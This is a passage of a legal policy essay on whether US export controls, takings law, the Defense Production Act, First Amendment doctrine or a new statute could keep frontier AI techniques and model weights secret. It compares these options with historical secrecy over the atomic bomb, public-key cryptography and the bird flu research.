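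Under the regulations as they stood in June, the objection to the letter is stronger than the government's reply. The government's policy argument is better than its legal one. Hoefer points out that officials can ask what a model adds to the abilities adversaries already have, or simply whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence that other models could do the same things matters only if officials ask the first question. Hoefer takes the second seriously too, because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, but he thinks the government should choose between them openly. The choice matters for secrecy because withholding a model protects little if rival models can do the same things.

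### The lawsuit and the November rule

One customer did sue: Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian citizens as developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, claiming that losing Fable 5 had done "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm to its business, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that the directive exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also claimed that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

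*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that the company in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government rescinded the directive. As in the *Progressive* case, the government withdrew its restriction and left the legal question unanswered.

Legion might have struggled in court even if the directive had stayed in force. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions under it from the ordinary law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers altogether or violated the Constitution, but these claims are harder to win than the usual one that an agency misread its rules or failed to explain itself. Anthropic's court victory in August, reported in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026),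 was in a separate dispute about the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

House members also raised questions about the action, writing in a letter dated 18 June that it appeared to be a significant new application of export controls to AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Because is-informed letters are private, outsiders cannot be sure how many developers have received one. Anthropic's became public only because the company announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

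In November 2026 Commerce issued a rule on a related form of remote access. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre abroad that the exporter knows will rent out computing power above a threshold, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The rule also formally removed 4E091, leaving the control list without any entry for the weights of frontier models.

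The rule applies to chips and the servers containing them, so it does not settle whether answering a prompt is an export. But it comes close to regulating access to models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can also apply when the data centre's customer is an intermediary that trains or provides AI models for a Chinese company. An American developer that serves Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia might therefore create a problem for the chips' supplier.

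The legal authority for the November rule is also in doubt. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. The bill has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Having supported the bill, BIS will find it harder to persuade a judge that it already had this power. Congress may still change the statute, and Lau and colleagues describe a push for stricter export controls in the annual defence bill after a scandal over chip sales to China.

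### Applying the rules to a government model

If officials classified the invented laboratory's model, export controls would add little protection. The munitions list has a category for classified items that do not appear elsewhere on it, so the ITAR would probably cover the weights. But foreign staff would already need special permission to see them, and the contractor's employees would already have promised secrecy. The government is largely exempt from export controls, since both sets of regulations have exceptions for official exports. The Energy Department could share the model with Britain without the licence that its contractor would need.

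The rules matter more if the model is sensitive but unclassified. Officials could require licences for foreigners without giving anyone a clearance or marking any documents. They could send the contractor a private letter, as they did with Anthropic, or add the weights to the list. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, 0Y521, for technology that BIS wants to control before writing a permanent entry. BIS used that category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. But BIS must publish such an entry, and a precise description could reveal what the secret model does.

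It is unclear whether the contractor would need a licence to let its foreign engineers in the United States handle the weights. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights probably is a release of technology, and 4E091 listed weights under technology. But Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which a company may give to a foreigner inside the United States without making a deemed export. Government lawyers would have trouble relying on both positions, because they would be describing the weights as knowledge in one case and as instructions to a machine in the other.

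An engineer who explains a training recipe to a foreign colleague has clearly released technology. The conversation is lawful without a licence only because no control list entry or government letter covers the recipe. Controlling the recipe would disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, because every meeting about the training run could be an export. A contractor would also have to keep the recipe from foreign engineers in its commercial teams, though its American engineers could use it freely.

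A licence would not help the citizen or the journalist, since they want to tell the public. If the citizen got unclassified records through a request and posted them online, the EAR would not apply to the records. The journalist could print unclassified test results on the same basis. Section 734.7 excludes only unclassified information from the EAR, so it would not cover classified results, and the arms regulations might also apply to them.

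The private lab is the only one of the five with no connection to the project, and export law is the first tool that clearly applies to it without requiring it to file anything. Commerce could send the lab an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence before it shares its rediscovered technique with any foreign national, including those on its own staff. To comply, the lab might have to take half its team off the work. But the lab could avoid the requirement by publishing the technique, because published technology is not subject to the EAR and an is-informed letter can only cover items that are. A lab that would otherwise have kept the technique as a trade secret would then have a reason to publish it.

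## Could the law silence independent developers of the same techniques?

Patent secrecy orders and export controls are hard to use against a private lab that has rediscovered the government project's training technique, because the lab need not apply for a patent and can avoid needing an export licence by publishing. Officials could try to bring the technique under government control, so that the rules on classified information apply, or they could ask Congress or a judge to forbid publication. The lab could challenge government control by asserting its property rights, and a publication ban by invoking the First Amendment.

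### Buying the technique or taking it

The simplest way for the government to control the technique is to buy it. Executive Order 13526 covers information that the government owns, so officials could then classify the technique and make the lab's staff sign secrecy agreements before doing more work on it. The lab could refuse to sell, and it would probably want a high price because it would be giving up publication and perhaps the use of the technique in its own products. A purchase also would not bind another lab that later made the same discovery. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court said that trade secret law gives an owner no claim against someone who independently invents the same thing.

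Officials may ask the lab to keep quiet, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in the 1960s when it asked four centrifuge companies to stop their research. But they may not coerce private parties in order to suppress speech they disfavour, as the Supreme Court unanimously held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The Court let the NRA proceed with its claim that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. If an official threatened to end the federal contracts of the lab's cloud provider unless it dropped the lab, *Vullo* would help the lab, but the ruling would not help a company that quietly gives in to stay on good terms with the government.

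If the lab won't sell, the government could consider taking the technique and paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the leading case on taking trade secrets, the Supreme Court held that they can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay for taking them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to win approval for pesticides, and the law let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. A statute had promised companies confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking, but Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted earlier or later. The Court refused to block the agency in advance and left Monsanto to seek compensation afterwards.

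If Congress authorised officials to take the lab's technique, a judge would probably not stop them on property grounds, and the lab would be left to dispute how much the government owed it. But Congress has not given officials a general power to condemn trade secrets. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the President requisition equipment and materials needed for defence until Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

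Ownership would also give the government only limited control. Monsanto feared that others would learn its secret, whereas the government wants the lab's researchers to stay silent about something they still know. As the new owner, the government might be able to enforce their confidentiality agreements with the lab, but there would be little to enforce if the lab had already told them to publish. Compensation would settle the property claim but not the claim that the government is suppressing speech. The government would also have to pay every later lab that found the same technique and had it taken.

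### The Defense Production Act and its limits

The parts of the Defense Production Act still in force let the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other business, allocate materials, finance production and collect information from industry. Mark and Scher doubt that these powers support a secrecy regime, because Congress designed the act to increase the supply of things the military needs, not to restrict who may have them. The act does forbid hoarding materials that the President has designated as scarce. Advanced chips might count as scarce, but model weights probably would not, because they are so easy to copy.

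They concede that a generous reading might let the President require cloud companies to favour customers the government has vetted, or to refuse the others. That could slow a lab's next training run, but it would not affect what the lab already knows.

Priority orders come closer, because a company generally has to accept one, but the Commerce Department's rules let it reject an order for something it does not supply. A lab that sells access to a model might therefore have to serve the Pentagon first, but it could probably refuse to sell its training methods if it had never sold them before. The information power is the only part of the act that a president has used to regulate frontier AI developers in general. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make them report large training runs, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before anyone had challenged it in court. The act restricts what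 officials may do with confidential reports, but the companies that file them remain free to publish.

The Supreme Court limited a president's power to act without a statute in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's mills. The Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution and that it came from neither. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power at the time, but the government had not used it because it considered the procedure too cumbersome.

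Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence. He thought presidential power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, weakest when the action went against the will of Congress, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. An order seizing the lab's technique would fall in the uncertain group at best. The lab could argue that the order belongs in the weakest group, since Congress let the requisition power expire and has written secrecy laws for nuclear data and patent applications but none for AI. The President's lawyers would stress his authority over defence and foreign affairs, but Truman made much the same argument in wartime and lost.

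### Code as speech in the encryption cases

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so posting it online could require an export licence. Several people challenged the rules, and their cases remain the closest precedents for restricting the publication of technical work that an adversary could also use.

Engineer Philip Karn wanted to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book's export but classified the disk as a munition. A Washington trial judge upheld the decision in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). He was willing to assume that the code was speech, but he thought the government was concerned with the disk's use in encrypting messages, not with any ideas in it. After the export rules changed, the appeals court returned the case to the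 trial court without deciding the free speech question.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, did better for a while. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). A trial judge held that both were speech. She even thought object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, was a protected language.

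In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed about the source code. The judges compared it to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs, because programmers write it partly for each other to read. They rejected the argument that code loses all protection because a computer can also run it, and they expressly did not rule on object code. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but before the court could rule, the government settled and allowed Bernstein to post his work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although Rozenshtein notes that other judges have cited it widely.

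*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has legal force, at least in the four states that its appeals court covers. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also told the trial judge to consider what the code could do when weighing the government's reasons. The export rules had already changed by then, and no final ruling on them followed.

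The law protects publishers of code less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but still upheld an order to remove it. The judges reasoned that the statute targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, regardless of any ideas it conveyed, so the statute only had to serve a substantial government interest and restrict no more speech than that interest required.

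The lab's paper would be in a stronger position than any of this software because it is closer to Karn's book and Junger's printed chapter, which officials did not restrict even while they controlled the electronic versions. The training code falls in between, since engineers read and discuss it but a rival could also run it right away. The Commerce Department could change its exclusion for published information, but according to the Harvard Law Review, the exclusion is a way of putting First Amendment values into the regulations. If the department deleted it, a judge would probably restore some of it.

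### Mark and Scher's argument, step by step

Mark and Scher apply these cases to two proposals for AI, one to license the release of powerful models and the other to classify research in private hands. The publisher, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says on its page for Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, that Mark did most of the work, that the subject lay outside his supervisors' expertise, and that readers should treat the study as a starting point.

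Their argument starts from the view that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They liken weights to object code, which they say the *Bernstein* court declined to protect. That slightly overstates the ruling, since the judges only left the question open.

Some suggest that algorithms may have weaker First Amendment protection in a company than in a university, because Bernstein was an academic and a company's methods are its property. I doubt that this would matter once a company decides to publish. The Supreme Court held in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) that speech does not lose protection because the speaker is a corporation, and readers can learn as much from a paper by company researchers as from one by professors. The commercial setting would matter more if the company were selling the algorithm as a product.

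They next argue that a law merely declaring AI research classified would not be a prior restraint, but that enforcing it with an injunction would be. In the Pentagon Papers case, the study had been classified for years, and the restraint began only when the government asked a judge to stop the newspapers from publishing it. This argument seems right for a law that only punishes people after publication. It is less convincing for a law that requires researchers to get permission first, because it would restrain them from the day it took effect, whether or not the government ever sued.

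An injunction would then have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher think only hard evidence could justify one. In 1979, when Judge Warren stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, he knew what such bombs do, whereas in 2025 nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government now has better evidence, because Anthropic has described a model that found security holes in every major operating system. But a finished model's abilities don't show what damage publishing one technique would cause.

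Mark and Scher think licensing the release of models is easier to defend. A licence can be lawful if officials follow clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. A judge might also treat safety tests as neutral about content, like a rule that limits noise at concerts regardless of the music. The government would then need only an important interest, and courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important. Mark and Scher point to rulings that upheld limits on software because of what it did. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), for example, a program gave customers instructions on when to trade currency futures, which they were supposed to follow mechanically. The judges did not treat the instructions as protected speech.

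Tests that look for particular text, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, are harder to call neutral. A judge would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a restriction no broader than necessary. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills, without proof that an attack was near. They compare such teaching to publishing a dangerous model that terrorists could use.

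The comparison has a serious weakness because the law in *Holder* applied to people who worked with the terrorist groups or under their direction. The Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefited those groups. A person who posts model weights publicly or a lab that publishes a paper has not coordinated with anybody. *Holder* would therefore give much stronger support to a ban on training a hostile army's engineers than to a ban on publication.

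### The dispute over weights

Scholars who deny that weights are speech usually start from how people use them. Rozenshtein argues that weights serve mainly as instructions for running a model, and that even an expert cannot learn what they mean by reading them. He answers the claim that weights express ideas about the model with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Otherwise every object and act would be protected as a description of itself. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct, and they stress that security researchers treat weights as valuable targets for theft.

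The opposing view is that banning the sharing of weights bans the sharing of knowledge, whatever its form. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Another comment that year, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) could support both comments. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling data about doctors' prescriptions and treated creating and sharing information as speech. Model weights are no less expressive than prescription data, but people buy the data to learn from it, whereas they download weights mostly to run the model.

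Much recent writing concerns the text that models produce, and it bears on model weights indirectly. Lyons reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that the judge in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies wrote in 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. The parties later settled. Lyons concludes that many chatbot answers are protected. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also defends protection for outputs and says the judge's reasoning defied law and logic. In Lawfare in 2024, Michel Paradis went further, arguing that laws aimed at language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny.

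Protection for a model's outputs limits the government's reasons for restricting its weights, but it does not make the weights speech, just as protection for a film does not make the projector speech. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. That argument is weaker for people who need to run a model on their own computers, such as researchers who examine its internal workings. He also acknowledges that a person might release weights as a political protest, although the government could still win such a case if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

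A court would probably let Congress restrict the release of model weights that can be used to attack computer networks, as long as the law targeted that ability and not the opinions in the model's output. No appeals court has decided the question. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wants advocates to find good test cases and move beyond the slogan about code. Ball also asks who outside the big labs has standing to sue.

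None of this gives the government a way to stop the private lab's paper. Rozenshtein, who opposes general protection for weights, expressly contrasts them with academic research and readable source code. Even if the government won the argument over weights, that would not let it suppress a written description of the training method.

### What a secrecy statute for AI would need

Any effort to bind independent researchers has to start with Congress, because courts now require clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to an emissions plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency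 has the power to classify private AI research today. Discussing the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Just Security observed that without broader safety rules, the department may be able to use only private orders to single companies.

No bill in Congress appears to propose a "born secret" category for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes nearest to giving the Energy Department authority over private models. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme, to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and to keep models off the market until they had complied. This would be a form of licensing for the release of models, and a researcher would not need the department's permission to publish a paper about a training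 method.

Whether a secrecy statute could work would depend mainly on how it defined the restricted information. The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data concerning" certain nuclear subjects, and most people never create any such data. The same wording applied to AI would cover university lectures, textbooks and much of the ordinary software industry. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how wide a definition can become. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, want governments to stop the race towards superhuman AI. The article would restrict any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or cheaper to develop or use. It would also restrict training methods for consumer hardware, better chips and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Countries would have to stop people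 from teaching, publishing or funding the research it bans outright.

The treaty is that broad because its drafters want to stop progress in general. An American statute with the same words would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, since it would silence a student who found a way to run a translation program on a cheaper phone. Ratifying the treaty would not save the statute, because the Supreme Court established in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids.

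A definition with some chance of surviving in court would name a harmful ability and cover only methods specific to it, such as a way of training models to attack power stations. The government would have to show that other countries and companies didn't already have the method, because a judge would see little point in suppressing one that a foreign lab had published. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court upheld a speech restriction in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) without requiring perfect tailoring, and they suggest borrowing risk categories from the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. But those categories describe models, and a researcher may not know whether her technique will help with attacks until somebody has trained a model with it.

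The technology also changes faster than legal definitions do. A note to *Article VIII* observes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, does not fit neatly into today's categories of pre-training, post-training and inference (running the finished model). A statute based on those categories might fail to cover the next important method and keep restricting obsolete ones.

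For this reason the "born secret" rule may be the wrong model for AI. If a technique were secret from the moment of its discovery, an engineer could break the law by mentioning it to a colleague before anyone had recognised its importance. A duty of secrecy that began when an official notified the lab in writing and gave reasons would be fairer and easier to defend in court. But officials would first have to learn of the technique, and a lab that posted it online at once would never receive a notice.

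The law would also need a way to end secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act requires officials to keep reviewing nuclear data but sets no deadline for releasing them. Congress would do better to make each AI restriction expire after a few months unless the agency renewed it, and to end it when someone without access to the secret published the same method. Officials would dislike the second rule because it would reward whoever published first, but keeping a restriction after independent publication would bind only the people who had obeyed it.

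The requirement of fast review by a judge has the clearest precedent. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, and a court convicted him even though the state admitted the censors would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It required the censor to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the judge's decision had to be brief, and the decision had to be prompt. The Invention Secrecy Act does not meet these standards, since the patent office acts first and the inventor has to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Atomic Energy Act's injunction procedure comes closer because the government must go to a judge, but Warren's order in 1979 lasted six months.

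Judges have already adapted *Freedman* to national security. The FBI can send telephone and internet companies letters demanding customer records and forbid them to disclose the demand. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the appeals court in New York accepted these gag orders only on the understanding that the government would go to court within 30 days of a company's objection, and suggested that the judge decide within another 60. A similar timetable could work for an AI technique, with closed hearings and cleared lawyers. But a company that receives such a letter learns the secret from the FBI, whereas the lab would be seeking to describe its own idea. A judge ought therefore to require stronger reasons from the government before silencing the lab.

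Slow rulemaking is also a problem for the agency. Mark and Scher calculate that the White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a major rule in draft and another 90 reviewing the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Approval to collect information from companies can take another 208 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Some exemption seems unavoidable because the field changes every few months. But an agency would rely on outside comments to learn that its definition mistakenly covered ordinary research, so a short comment period would be safer than none.

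Congress would also have to settle how the statute fits with other laws. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may override state rules on nuclear risks from AI. A new federal secrecy law could similarly conflict with state laws that require developers to publish safety information. A lab that had to stop using its own technique would probably invoke *Monsanto* and demand compensation, and Congress could provide for that compensation in advance.

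### Whether AI is enough like the bomb

Proposals of this kind depend on a comparison with nuclear weapons, which officials now make routinely. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire advanced AI. The next year the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons are steering policy off course, but she thinks they help draw attention to the danger of putting so much responsibility in one person's hands. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few AI companies alone decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. That is an argument for supervising company executives, which does not require keeping their researchers' discoveries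 secret.

Her main contrast is that a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when individuals misuse it. She cites two experts who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. The difference counts against a prior restraint on research, because a training technique is one step further from harm than a released model.

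Supporters of secrecy can reply that they are borrowing a legal design and need not prove that AI behaves like a bomb. Mark and Scher make roughly this argument when they call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent. It shows that Congress can protect a category of private knowledge, provide for declassification and later let industry use it, as Congress did in 1954. On this view it doesn't matter that models have peaceful uses, because reactors have them too. Supporters could even use the point about release in their favor, since published weights are a finished product, while anyone who reads a published warhead design still needs plutonium.

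The reply is good for weights but much weaker for techniques. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium helped keep nuclear technology secret. Mark and Scher accept that the barriers to developing AI are far lower, and say that monitoring secrecy would be extremely difficult without a robust classification scheme. The lower barriers also undermine the scheme they propose. If many teams have the computers, the data and the same published papers, several of them will be close to the same technique. To enforce a secrecy statute, the government would have to find and silence every American team among them, while teams abroad carried on.

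## How well legal secrecy has held dual-use knowledge

If several teams are close to the same AI technique, a secrecy law can at best delay its spread, and past cases give some idea of how long. Governments have tried to restrict knowledge of the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography, and the publication of two papers on bird flu. In each case outsiders got the idea within months or years, though other things, such as materials or practical skill, were harder to get.

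### The atomic bomb

The basic idea behind the atomic bomb was public before anyone tried to hide it. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that neutrons split uranium. Laboratories in other countries soon confirmed it, and by March 1939 physicists knew that each split released two or three more neutrons, which made a bomb conceivable.

No law required physicists to keep their fission results secret in 1939 and 1940, but some tried to. Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold results in February 1939. The effort failed that year, partly because the Americans had trouble agreeing with the leading French group, but it worked better in 1940. Besides the graphite measurement, physicists held back a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton on making plutonium in a reactor, which Quist thinks could have pointed German scientists to an easier route to a bomb.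 In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. Sensitive papers went to a few researchers, and journals were to print them later with the original date so that the authors kept the credit.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded from this that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

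The Manhattan Project replaced voluntary restraint with strict Army rules. People could learn only what their job required, a practice called compartmentalisation. According to Quist, it significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly contributed to a near-accident with enriched uranium at Oak Ridge. It kept the project out of the newspapers and unknown to most of the government, but Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on British and American bomb research since 1941.

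On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Army released the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained the physics and the methods that had succeeded in producing bomb material, which were separating uranium isotopes by gaseous diffusion or with magnets and making plutonium in graphite reactors. Smyth left out implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives that the Nagasaki bomb used, and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to settle what its scientists could talk about, and he warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more risked prosecution under the Espionage Act. By early 1946, Soviet publishers had printed about 30,000 copies of a translation.

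Spies gave the Soviet Union much of what the Smyth Report omitted. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave a courier a description of the implosion bomb in June 1945, before the first test. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also passed on information about implosion. The Espionage Act and the Army's clearances did not stop either man. Fuchs confessed in 1950, after the Soviet Union had the bomb.

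The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The device was a close copy of the American design. That summer, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953. The historian David Holloway has judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that spying saved it about two or three years. His estimate fits with the Soviet test in September 1951 of a lighter and more powerful bomb that Soviet physicists had designed themselves.

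Shortages explain much of the remaining time. The Soviet Union had little uranium in 1945, and its first plutonium production reactor did not start until June 1948. Britain also took years to build a bomb, although its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the design. The Atomic Energy Act cut off American help in 1946. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, more than five and a half years later. Knowing the design saved a country some mistakes, but it still had to build the reactors and chemical plants.

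The hydrogen bomb comes closer to testing whether secrecy can protect an idea. Teller and Ulam worked out the key principle in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Soviet physicists reached it in 1954 and tested it in November 1955. Most historians think they found it largely by themselves, although some suspect that intelligence or fallout gave them hints. The Atomic Energy Act kept the principle out of American newspapers until 1979, but the Soviet Union had it within about three years.

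Nuclear controls have worked best on materials. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium remain hard to make, and governments control them closely. Secrecy protected detailed engineering drawings less well, and Klaus Fuchs gave some of the most important ones to the Soviet Union. The idea of a fission bomb was hardly secret at all.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret another key that unlocks it.

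James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he could not find suitable mathematics. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found it in November 1973, reportedly in one evening. His method is essentially the one now called RSA. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ thought the methods impractical on the computers of the time and did not use them.

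Researchers in the United States then made the same discoveries without access to GCHQ's work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a method for agreeing on keys in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA in the spring of 1977. Ellis's idea had stayed secret for nearly seven years and Cocks's method for about three and a half.

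GCHQ kept its documents secret much longer, for almost 28 years under British secrecy rules. It acknowledged the work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the secret had little value, because companies were already selling software based on the American discoveries. The method needed no rare materials and could fit on a page, so only luck and the small number of people working on the problem delayed its rediscovery.

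Another technique in cryptography stayed secret for longer. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a government encryption standard found differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by studying how small changes in a message alter its coded form. The NSA already knew of it and asked IBM to keep quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. Few academics studied codebreaking in 1974, which probably helped keep the technique secret. AI developers can't count on that, since thousands of researchers now work on training methods.

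### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

American officials had no good legal way to stop academic work on cryptography. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at a coming conference might violate the arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers worried about Martin Hellman's students, so Hellman presented their work himself. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the export rules, as then written, were unconstitutional when applied to privately developed cryptographic ideas.

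After the embarrassment over the Davida and Nicolai secrecy orders, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, tried persuasion. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group of officials and academics. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication and consider its requests for changes. Authors could refuse without penalty. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent opposing any such restraint.

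Some researchers submitted their papers to the NSA for review, and by most accounts the agency objected to few of them. Foreign cryptographers had no reason to use the system, and Americans could ignore it. It faded during the 1980s as academic cryptography grew into an international field with its own conferences. In 1989 Xerox submitted Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers for review, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

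The voluntary system worked in 1940, when physicists feared Hitler and only a few dozen people could do the important experiments. Cryptographers in the 1980s mostly saw their work as protecting privacy, and many distrusted the agency that asked them to keep quiet. AI researchers are probably divided in the same way, although those who fear the technology itself might cooperate more readily.

Export controls on encryption products lasted longer than the review of papers. Until the government relaxed them around 2000, American companies often sold weakened versions of their software abroad. The controls delayed the spread of convenient, well-made products, but the underlying mathematics was available in university libraries.

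### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams independently produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both teams. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September, and the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

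On 20 December 2011 the government announced that its biosecurity advisory board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise. Under Reagan's directive on fundamental research, classification was the main way officials could restrict the results, and they did not use it. The editors were willing to wait if the government set up a way to share the full papers with health officials and scientists who needed them.

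Nobody created a system in time for sharing the sensitive details of the H5N1 bird flu papers only with people who needed them. Public health agencies in countries with infected poultry had a strong claim to the details, so the list of recipients would have been long and international. Withholding the details could also have meant that the papers no longer qualified for the exclusion of published research from export controls. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

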